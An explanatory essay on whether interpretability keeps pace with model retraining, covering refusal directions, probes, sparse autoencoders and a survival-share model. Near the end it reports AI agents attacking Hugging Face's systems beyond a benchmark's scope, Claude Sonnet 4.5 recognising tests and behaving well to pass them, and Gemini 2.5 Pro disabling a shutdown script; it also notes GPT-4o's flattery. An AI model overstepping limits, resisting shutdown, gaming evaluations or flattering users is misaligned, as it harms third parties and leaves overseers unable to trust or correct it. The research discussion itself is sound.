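# Can understanding of a neural network keep pace with its retraining and replacement?

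## What it means to understand a network that keeps changing

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems. Most of its results describe one particular network. Companies keep compressing their models, training them further and replacing them, so by the time a finding is published, few people may still use the model it describes. How much this matters depends on how much of the finding also holds for the model's successor, which depends on the kind of finding.

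### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation runs through a stack of layers, perhaps 16 in a small model and 80 in a large one. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads these lists and adds something to them. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer makes two additions. First, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Then a block of artificial neurons (the MLP) works on each position separately. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the list at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, then

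$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and they differ from input to input. The weights are the numbers inside $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{MLP}$ that determine what each layer adds, and they stay the same for every input. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

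Training sets these weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the predictions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

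Someone can read every weight in a network and still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They held that a description must be compact to count as understanding, and doubted that a compact one exists for networks with human-like abilities, because such networks store so much irregular detail about the world. In their view, what people do understand is the training recipe. They were writing before most of the methods described below existed, but the distinction still matters for changing models, because a developer can reuse a recipe for the next model even when none of the weights carry over.

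### How a deployed model changes

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, but one product name can cover several versions. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each of the company's model identifiers stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new identifier (though the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers, can change and slightly alter behaviour). By contrast, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. The company began rolling out another version on 24 April 2025, found that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and started to withdraw it on 28 April. A finding about "GPT-4o" is therefore about whichever version was running at the time.

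The smallest routine change is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to the nearest value the smaller format allows. It involves no training, so the architecture and everything the network has learned stay the same, up to rounding error.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often sample answers to imitate. The architecture stays fixed and the weights start from their old values, but most of them change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after this kind of training and found that only 6% to 15% of the weights had kept their values. Low-rank adaptation, a variant that uses fewer resources, leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices in each layer. *LoRA* (2021),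 which introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. The activations still change, because the extra matrices feed into every layer's output.

In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This changes fewer weights than training by imitation does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, with 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps. The changes were scattered over nearly all layers, so there is no large untouched block where old findings would automatically stay true.

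Rounding is part of the reason so many weights stay the same. Models commonly compute with 16-bit numbers, which don't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero training signal at each step, but about 99% keep the same 16-bit value. The network computes with the rounded values, so those weights are unchanged in the network that runs. But the share of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how much of the mechanism survives, since changing 14% of the weights was enough to turn a base model into DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

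A new pretraining run starts from new random weights. Even if the architecture and data stay the same, no individual weight or component has a counterpart in the old model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that an attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so if head 1 in layer 3 does some job in one model, there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 to do it in another, even with identical architecture and data.

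When the architecture changes, the old frame of reference is lost too. The new model may have a different number of layers or activation lists of a different length. If the lengths differ, a vector taken from the old model can't be added to the new model's activations. The new model is still trained to predict text, on much of the same data and perhaps with the same recipe.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines an update as a change to the weights or their numerical format that keeps the architecture, so layer 12 is still layer 12 after the update. Quantization, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are all updates in this sense. A model from a new pretraining run is a newly trained model, whatever its name. The distinction can be unclear in practice. OpenAI describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base, so two successive versions of GPT-4o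 may both have been trained from the same base, rather than the later one from the earlier.

### What interpretability research produces

In some methods, researchers start with a concept and look for it in the network. The simplest method uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. To build a probe for cats, researchers would run the model on texts that do and don't mention cats, record the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, cautions that a probe can detect a property the model never uses.

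A direction is a vector in the space of activations that stands for a concept. In the cat example, researchers could compute one by subtracting the average activations on text that doesn't mention cats from the average on text that does. They can also add a direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. This tests whether the direction has a causal role, which a probe does not show.

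With other methods, researchers start with the network's parts and try to work out what they do. Individual neurons are poorly suited to this because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of features, ideally one per concept, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. One well-known feature, from a model with only 512 neurons, seemed to stand for God. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points to evidence that the concepts an SAE recovers also depend on the data used to train the SAE, which makes it harder to compare dictionaries across versions of a model.

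A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and, some lines later, "Marie" again. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. At the later "Marie", a second head uses these records to find the position that followed the earlier "Marie" and raises the probability of the token there, "Curie".

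Explanations in words usually describe one of these products. An explanation such as "This feature stands for God" can be wrong even when the feature is real. Astral Codex Ten recounts that closer inspection showed a feature with this label might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection at all.

### Three things called understanding

People use "understanding" for at least three different achievements here, and a new version threatens them to different degrees.

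Some findings about neural networks are facts about a single version, such as that two particular heads form an induction circuit, or that a particular vector separates harmful from harmless requests at layer 14. Others are regularities that hold across many models, such as that language models of many sizes develop induction heads. Trott borrows terms from older sciences, calling the description of individual cases "idiographic" and the search for general laws "nomothetic". He argues that interpretability researchers seek general laws while studying a handful of cases, without much theory about when they can generalize from those cases.

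The third is a working tool, such as a probe that flags harmful requests or a vector that reliably changes behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Tools achieve a practical goal but may not depend on knowledge of mechanisms, since a probe can work without anyone knowing why.

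The refusal direction shows how these come apart. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the average activations,

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t).$$

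They computed this vector at every layer and several token positions and kept the most effective one. Adding it made each of 13 models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model. In an invented example with only two activations, the harmful requests might average (3, 1) before fine-tuning and (2, 3) after, and the harmless ones (1, 1) before and (2, 1) after. The difference between the averages changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The averages are now the same along the old direction, but along the new one they are as far apart as they were before. The old direction is therefore useless for telling the two groups apart in the new version, though it is true of both versions that a direction separates harmful from harmless requests.

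Drift in real networks is a matter of degree. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 models on ordinary reasoning problems and dialogue. They recomputed the refusal direction at successive checkpoints and measured its cosine similarity to the original (1 for no drift, 0 for a right angle). The direction drifted in all three, most sharply after the first pass through the data, and drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers.

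The subtraction always yields some vector, so recomputing it at a later checkpoint doesn't by itself show that the new vector still controls refusal. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They built the direction separately in 11 models of between 16 and 80 layers and tested each one by adding it. Ten of the models then refused at least half of a set of harmless requests. The exception, Mistral-7B, had refused only 9% of harmful requests before this, so there was little refusal to find. In the largest model, the direction worked only at three quarters of the way through the layers, while halfway was enough for the others.

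The regularity also needs careful wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including safety refusals and refusals for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. The evidence supports saying that chat models have directions that control refusal, but not that every model has one universal refusal vector.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes the risk that an old probe will no longer reliably read a distinction that the updated model still encodes. But when Duan tested four kinds of probe across a range of updates, those for refusal held up best, so a probe can evidently keep working despite some drift in the direction it reads.

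### The question

Suppose researchers have $K$ findings about the current version of a model. A share $s$ of those findings (the survival share) still holds for the next version, and researchers add $g$ new ones before that version is replaced. They then have $sK + g$ findings. If $s$ and $g$ stay constant, the total levels off at $g/(1-s)$. With 100 new findings per version, the total levels off at 200 if half survive each change and at 1,000 if nine in ten do. Let $N$ be the amount there is to know about a version. Understanding keeps pace if $K/N$ holds steady or rises, and $K/N can fall even while $K$ grows if $N$ grows faster. Findings don't come in equal units and nobody has measured $N$, so these formulas only organize the question, but they show which quantities people can disagree about.

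They can disagree about $s$, which may be high for an update and much lower for a newly trained model, and which surely differs for facts, regularities and tools. They can also disagree about $g$, which depends on how long a version stays in use compared with the time interpretation takes, whether researchers can study only the difference between two versions instead of starting over, and whether AI systems can do some of the interpreting. $N$ may grow as models become more capable, or capable models may be more orderly inside and easier to interpret. Some researchers would reject $K/N$ as the measure because they think a few tools that work on the current version are enough for people's actual purposes.

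## The case that understanding falls behind

On the pessimistic view, $K/N$ falls. Researchers learn more about their models every year, but each release makes some old findings obsolete and adds more to explain. People could then understand a shrinking share of their AI systems even as interpretability research progresses, and the share would shrink fastest when models improve fastest.

### Horvitz and West on AI that builds AI

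TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in 2026 that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of how it works. They think this is partly because AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems. Each cycle may improve performance while the people in charge learn less about what produced the improvement. They call this "operational opacity", in which the results stay visible but the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain.

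Lillicrap and Kording thought that people do understand training recipes. Operational opacity would threaten even that understanding, because if AI systems write the recipes, people may have to interpret the recipes as well as the networks.

Horvitz and West also expect AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to drift away from human language as they communicate more with each other, which would make their joint behaviour hard for outsiders to follow. They call this interactional opacity. In a July 2026 incident, investigators had difficulty with the amount of text they had to analyse, but the agents had not left human language behind. OpenAI agents that had a coding benchmark to solve had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that the outside investigators faced so much evidence that they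 handed much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable. The investigators could still read what the attacking agents had written, including one agent's note that the attack was outside the intended scope and that its peers were doing it anyway.

Horvitz and West ask for something fairly modest. They consider partial understanding useful if it helps people catch risks early, and they don't think anyone needs to understand every parameter. They want AI systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations people can examine. They also worry that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI.

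### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), are more pessimistic about the research itself. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its neurons, features and circuits. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere. Like the weather, a neural network has a huge number of parts that affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. They argue that greater complexity makes networks both more powerful and more opaque. If so, the same changes that improve a model make it harder to understand.

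They also make an argument from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary of the model's main features might be possible, but it would leave out the rare cases, where the risks often are.

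This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a much weaker one against explaining a single behaviour that briefly, which is what most interpretability research attempts. File size is also a poor measure of how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers. This suggests that a network can contain a lot of redundancy, so a model with twice as many weights may not need twice as much explanation.

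Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a bad record. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that a decade of work has produced almost nothing. That may be too harsh on DeepMind, at least, which later released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, according to VandeHei and Allen.

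Hendrycks and Hiscott do see promise in representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons and largely ignores individual circuits. The refusal direction is one such tool. So they are pessimistic about explaining mechanisms but fairly optimistic about controlling models without explaining them. But anyone who relies on a direction in activation space still has to check whether it works after the next update.

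Their scepticism has a precedent in Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie complained that interpretability researchers mostly explain phenomena already discovered by other means. For example, asking models to copy random text at different points in training is enough to show that they suddenly learn to continue repeated sequences. Interpretability added that induction heads appear at the same time. If interpretability only explains behaviour that has already been observed, it is little help in anticipating how the next model will behave.

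Segerie later became more favourable towards interpretability. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he had come to think that people might control a model through its activations. He still held that interpretability had not reliably predicted what future systems would do.

### What the argument has to assume

None of this yet shows that the understood share falls. For that, the pessimist needs four premises:

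1. Findings belong to one version of a model.
2. Developers keep replacing versions.
3. Each new version has more in it to explain.
4. Explaining a version takes too long for researchers to start again each time.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the most careful argument that a finding applies reliably only to the instance researchers tested, on the occasions when they tested it. They are mainly concerned with closed models, which outsiders can use only by sending and receiving text. When they wrote, the name GPT-4o covered three versions, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024, and users who didn't specify a version could find the default had changed. They also cite tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers, where the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of a model differed in performance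 by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are now unavailable, so nobody can repeat the tests on them.

Closed products pose another problem, because the company may surround the language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, and can change any of these without saying so. An outsider who sees different behaviour in June than in March can't tell whether the network changed or something around it did. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies let users choose an exact version and promise to keep it available. Anthropic does the first of these through fixed identifiers.

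Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid most of these difficulties. A researcher can store a copy, and a finding about that copy will stay true. This makes the science repeatable, but it doesn't keep the finding relevant, because in ten years someone could confirm a circuit in a 2024 model that nobody uses any more.

The versioning argument from Michaelov and colleagues shows that nobody should assume a finding holds for the next version without checking, but it doesn't show that findings fail to hold. Even if nine findings in ten survive an update, researchers don't know in advance which nine, so they have to retest all of them. Retesting can take much less work than the original discovery. Someone who already knows how to compute a refusal direction can recompute it on the next version with the same few hundred instructions.

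Users of AI systems lose understanding in a similar way. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor using an AI system to diagnose two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after. The system gives two different diagnoses. The newer one isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't tell what changed. Hatherley calls this update opacity. He cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates upset users' expectations and sharply reduced the joint performance of people and machines. Performance eventually recovered as users learned how the new version behaved. An update can therefore destroy working knowledge quickly, but people can rebuild it if the system then stays the same for long enough.

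Developers can't easily avoid this by updating less. Hatherley explains that a system that isn't updated gets worse as conditions diverge from its training data, for example when a hospital starts to see different kinds of patients or changes its record-keeping software. Telling users about every change doesn't help either. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that a clinician in the middle of acute care has no time to read update documentation, and that the important changes would be buried among the rest. They propose that developers set thresholds and tell each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system.

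The premise that each version contains more to explain is plausible only for some changes. Quantizing a model, for example, teaches it nothing new. But a much larger model from a new pretraining run can probably do things its predecessor couldn't, and something inside it must account for them. A pessimist should therefore expect the share of the model that is understood to fall mainly when a newly trained model replaces an older one.

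To show how long explanation can take, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. Researchers worked intensively for months to identify a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete even for that task.

Segerie's examples come from much smaller models. One is a circuit in GPT-2 small that makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word in certain sentences. He estimated that explaining the circuit and how researchers found it would take a three-hour video, and the explanation leaves out why the model considers those two names at all. These examples show how slow the work was in 2022 and 2023, when people did most of it by hand, but not that it has to be that slow.

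### A simple model of the shrinking share

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. The numbers in it are invented, and none of the writers above uses this formula.

Let $u$ be the share of the current version that people understand, and let $s$ be the survival share, as before. Suppose that the amount there is to know grows by a fraction $c$, and that researchers add new findings worth a fraction $g$ of the old total. (In the earlier formula $g$ was a number of findings; here it's a share.) Then people know $su + g$ about the new version, measured against the old total, and the new total is $1 + c$. The new share is

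$$u' = \frac{su + g}{1 + c},$$

which is smaller than $u$ whenever

$$g < u\,(1 + c - s).$$

If $u = 0.20$, $s = 0.8$, $c = 0.3$ and $g = 0.05$, then 0.16 of the original 0.20 survives, and new findings bring the total to 0.21. People know slightly more than before, but there is now 1.3 times as much to know, so the share they understand falls from 20% to about 16%. Keeping it at 20% would have required $g = 0.10$, twice as many new findings.

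If $s$, $c$ and $g$ stay the same at every release, the share settles at $g/(1 + c - s)$. The table gives this long-run value for four cases, each starting from a share of 20%.

| Case | $s$ | $c$ | $g$ | Share after one release | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 16% | 10% |
| Every finding survives | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 19% | 17% |
| Twice as many new findings | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 20% | 20% |
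| Nothing more to explain | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 21% | 25% |

Even if researchers never lost a finding, the share of the network they understand would still fall in this scenario, because the amount to know grows faster than their knowledge. The pessimistic argument therefore doesn't require updates to wipe out old findings, and showing that findings survive answers only part of it.

The starting assumptions are also more generous to researchers than they look, because $g$ is a fraction of a growing total. Researchers have to produce 30% more at each release to keep $g$ at 0.05. With that growth, they would understand about 11% of the model after five releases. If they produced the same absolute amount each time, they would understand about 6%, and the share would keep falling towards zero.

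Whether the share falls also depends on where it starts. If people understand only 5% of the current version, the same values of $s$, $c$ and $g$ raise the share to about 7%, because there is less old knowledge to lose or dilute. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that interpretability has achieved almost nothing, the share can hardly shrink. Their view is better stated as a claim that $g$ is tiny, so the share stays low. Horvitz and West think that people's understanding is getting worse, which requires the share to start high enough to fall.

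### Where the model could mislead

Nobody can measure $u$. There is no complete list of what there is to know about a network, and different methods divide it up differently. Counting the features in a sparse autoencoder doesn't solve this, because researchers choose the dictionary's size. Researchers therefore can't tell whether people understand 20% of a current model or 0.2%, or whether that figure fell last year. They can measure how often a particular kind of finding survives a particular kind of change, so $s$ is much easier to study than $u$.

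The formula also counts every finding equally, though some matter far more than others. Segerie gives the example of a feature that seems to represent a gun. The feature might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising dangerous objects, and people can't tell which from the feature alone. Thousands of findings like this could matter less than one reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. People could lose most of their findings at each release and still be better off if the ones they kept or added were important enough.

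VandeHei and Allen report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard". Alignment auditors check whether a model has goals or habits that its developers didn't intend. Hubinger thought they would need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it bears more directly on what people care about than any count of features does.

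The most serious objection to the formula is that a general law counts for every version at once. The formula treats old findings as a fixed stock that covers a smaller share of the model as the model grows. But a law about language models in general may apply to the new parts of a new model as soon as that model exists. Suppose that half of the understood 20% comes from such laws, and that they cover 10% of every version. The other half still follows the formula and stays at $(0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.05)/1.3 = 0.10$, or 10%. The total therefore stays at 20%, even though the survival of specific findings, the growth in what there is to know and the output of new research are unchanged.

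Much depends, then, on whether such laws exist and how much they explain. Trott looked for one in attention heads that attend to the previous token, like the first head in the induction circuit. He compared nine training runs, each starting from different random weights, for each of four small Pythia models (a family of open models built for research). The heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. A researcher who had studied one run could have predicted roughly when such heads would appear in another, but would still have had to search for them. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention, which doesn't fully establish what they do, and his largest model had only 410 million weights, far fewer than GPT-3. His result makes it more likely that general laws exist,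 but we still don't know whether they explain 10% of a current model or almost none of it.

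## The case that understanding can keep up, or need not be complete

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI was ahead of the effort to interpret it and was advancing very quickly, but that interpretability had a real chance of maturing in time to matter. Other researchers, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, have stopped aiming for full understanding because they think partial understanding is enough to make models safer.

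### Amodei's race

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

Amodei compared what he wanted to a medical scan. A doctor might use an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and then use another MRI to check the treatment. A developer would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that users could exploit, train it further to correct them, and scan it again. Amodei therefore assumes that models keep changing. Old scan results can go out of date as long as the scanner still works on the retrained model.

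In a footnote he warned that the scanner could stop working if developers train a model directly to produce good scans, because the model may learn to do that without becoming any safer. He wanted interpretability to act as a hidden test, separate from the training meant to make a model safe. Even using scans to guide changes to the training leaks a little information about the test each time, so he advised against doing this too often within one production run.

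Amodei's optimism rested largely on recent results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had used an AI system to label them. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggered a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

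He acknowledged that this covered little, since he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The billion is a guess, but if it is right, 30 million is about 3% at best. A low starting point doesn't weaken his side of the argument, because in the survival-share model, each release can remove only a little understanding when the share understood is small.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, and expected a true "MRI for AI", reliable even on very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. If AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" arrived in 2027 and the "MRI" in 2030, people would spend three years with systems they couldn't properly examine.

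To close this gap, Amodei wanted more companies, academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability, and he particularly encouraged neuroscientists to join. He wanted governments to make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He didn't want them to require scans yet, because it wasn't clear what such a law should specify. He also argued that export controls on chips to China could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Two years wouldn't quite cover the gap in the example above, but Amodei thought partial progress would still help, because every advance lets people find more of a model's problems.

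At the time, Amodei doubted that AI companies would slow down to reduce risk, given how much money was at stake. He has since called for a slower pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei has published a second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Slower releases would help interpretability whichever methods turn out to work, because researchers would have more time to study each version.

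### Potts's replies to the sceptics

Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers the sceptics more directly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He considers the claim that explanations of increasingly complex systems must become too complex to use, a view close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists still seem to be trying to understand.

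The comparison with biology is a fair reply to the claim that networks are too complex to understand. Researchers can record every activation in a network and rerun it as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a brain. But the comparison is less convincing about pace. What biologists learned about fruit flies decades ago is still useful because fruit flies haven't changed much since, whereas developers replace networks with more capable ones every few months. The comparison supports Potts's case only if successive models resemble one another about as much as members of a species do.

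Some of his other examples suggest that knowledge can outlast the model it came from when engineers build it into later models. The discovery of induction heads, he notes, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Researchers who studied how transformers keep track of the order of tokens found the original scheme limited and developed better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. But these findings are about how a type of network works in general, and a developer who wants to know whether a particular new model is deceptive needs more specific knowledge.

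Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer and that he has no success story to point to. People noticed GPT-4o's flattery from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or a set of activations responsible. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise.

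### How the race might be won

Neither Amodei nor Potts explains in detail how researchers could keep up with a stream of new versions. Researchers might do so in three main ways, which don't exclude one another.

Understanding could keep pace most easily if old findings carried over from one version of a model to the next. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning a model to write better code would change how it recognises a harmful request. Even a model trained from scratch learns to predict much the same kind of text as its predecessor, usually with a similar design, so it may arrive at similar solutions. If so, researchers could spend most of their time studying what is new in each version.

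Researchers might also be able to study only what changed in an update. If an update adds only 5% to a model's existing mechanism, explaining the addition should take far less work than explaining the whole model. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an ambitious plan of this kind in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Researchers would monitor training, detect structure as it forms in the model, and use it to improve an estimator, a method that works out how the model behaves from its mechanism instead of from samples of its output. The estimator would then give the probability of a catastrophic failure, for example, even if no test had produced one. If this worked, researchers would already have an explanation of the network when training finished.

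But a change is hard to understand without some understanding of what it changed. Knowing that fine-tuning made a feature more active doesn't help much if nobody knows what the feature does. Winer's plan avoids this by following training as it happens, but someone who starts with an existing model has a backlog of earlier training to understand. His plan also ends with developers training the model to lower the estimated risk, which resembles what Amodei warned against. The estimate would have to stay accurate while training pushed it down.

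The remaining possibility is that AI systems do most of the interpreting. The output of interpretability research would depend much less on the number of researchers than on the number and quality of AI systems. The progress that produces more capable models would also produce better interpreters of them. Anthropic's automatic labelling of features was an early step. Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, expected a model to contain millions, and were working on automating the search. People would still need some way to check the results, since otherwise they would be relying on a second system they don't understand.

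Research could also speed up as it progresses. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that explaining some of a network's neurons makes the others easier to explain, much as each answer in a crossword gives letters for the next. In the survival-share model, the rate of new findings would then rise with the share already understood. Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that Cammarata suspects understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding just the parts people care about most, though Cammarata calls the most hopeful version of his view highly speculative. Some people at OpenAI greeted the work as historic, while Mowshowitz found it solid but overstated in some ways. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the optimistic view. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company says it wants to build tools for understanding,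 editing and debugging neural networks as engineers do with ordinary software.

### Why DeepMind changed its goal

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason that ambitious work, both the team's own and other people's, had made less progress than the team had hoped. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, long chains of written reasoning and many steps of action.

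They also listed specific obstacles. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a network's activations exactly, and the remaining error showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component of a network, others partly compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled component was doing. A modern AI system also samples text, calls other software and carries on long exchanges, so explaining a single pass through the network leaves much of the system's behaviour unexplained.

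The team's experience with sparse autoencoders changed how it measures progress. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately while using fewer features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score meant in practice. The team learned more by trying to use the autoencoders for practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal representation of whether it can recall facts about a given person or thing.

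The team now begins many projects with what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for very powerful AI. It then picks a proxy task that researchers can attempt on a current model and clearly succeed or fail at. It tries the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. For more open-ended work, it tries to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

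Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey took a direction associated with recognising a test and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. The team had computed the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team had partly repaired a test that had stopped working, even though it understood very little of what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5. Potts had written a few months earlier that he had no success story to point to, and this is a reasonable candidate for one.

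Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve the network's internals. DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they investigated no further.

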